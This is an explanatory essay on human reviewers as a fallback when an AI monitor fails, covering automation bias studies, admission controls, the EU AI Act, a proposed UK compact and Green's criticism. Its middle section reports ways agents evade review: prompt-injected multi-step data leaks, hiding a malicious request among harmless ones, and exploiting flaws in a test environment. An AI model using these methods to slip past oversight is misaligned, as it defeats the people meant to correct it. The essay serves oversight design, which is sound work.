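A reviewer may accept a monitor's rating of an action as safe even after learning that the monitor has failed. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors, each with 20 hours of AI training. Half could consult ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with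 84.9% for the others, who could consult unaltered advice.

Experience does not remove the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

Other studies found less of this bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate among those where it was wrong must be higher. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker evidence of the bias, or none, when experts did realistic work. Hiding the scores takes almost no effort, so the company should do it even if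 the effect is small.

None of these experiments tested trained reviewers taking over from a failed monitor. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. A company has to test its own reviewers to know how well they would do.

### Overseeing a more capable system

Even an alert reviewer may be unable to judge the work of a more skilled agent. Someone who could not have written a program may not see what is wrong with it, even with extra time.

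One possible way round this is to follow the railway's practice, where a pilot controls which train enters the line without having to judge how well the driver drives. A person can similarly check that only one agent has access to a database, that the database has a recent backup, and that the agent can spend no more than £1,000. None of these checks requires understanding the agent's plan, however capable the agent is.

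Like fixed rules, this approach stops working when the action itself is dangerous. Keeping one of two trains off a single line prevents them from colliding, whatever they are carrying. But a program with a back door is just as dangerous when it is the only one admitted.

Controlling admission also fails when several acceptable actions add up to a forbidden one. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, whether or not the screen stated the combined effect.

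Unlike a train, which cannot persuade the pilot or leave the rails to avoid a signal, an agent can write a persuasive request or bury a harmful one among many harmless ones. In one of Turan's simulations, where a system sent most routine actions to a reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give a malicious one a 40% chance of approval. An agent that finds a flaw in its test environment, as OpenAI's models did, may be able to act without asking anyone.

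The person in charge can still refuse to allow a type of action that nobody can judge. That would block much of the agents' most valuable work, such as writing software and giving advice, until the monitor is working again.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or disregard them. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, but the Act leaves developers to work out what that state is.

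Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it from 2 August 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Stand-alone systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. An agent that issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

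On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. The proposal has no legal force. One of its four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

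In a letter briefing Burnham on the risks, AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

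### Green's criticism

A legal duty to put people in charge does not make them able to do the job. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. People cannot reliably do what the policies require, partly because they often have to check algorithms that outperform them. The policies also create a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify using faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, front-line staff can take the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the algorithm.

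Both problems could affect the company in the example. Managers might accept a weaker monitor because they think people will catch what it misses. If a reviewer then approved a harmful request that was the 60th of their shift, the company could blame the reviewer. The records from step 5 would at least show how many requests the reviewer had handled and what was on the screen.

Green recommends institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. A company could provide similar evidence by running the whole procedure as a drill, with fake dangerous requests among the real ones. If its reviewers refused only one dangerous request in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should not count them as a fallback. It should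 plan to halt the agents or run the service without agents.
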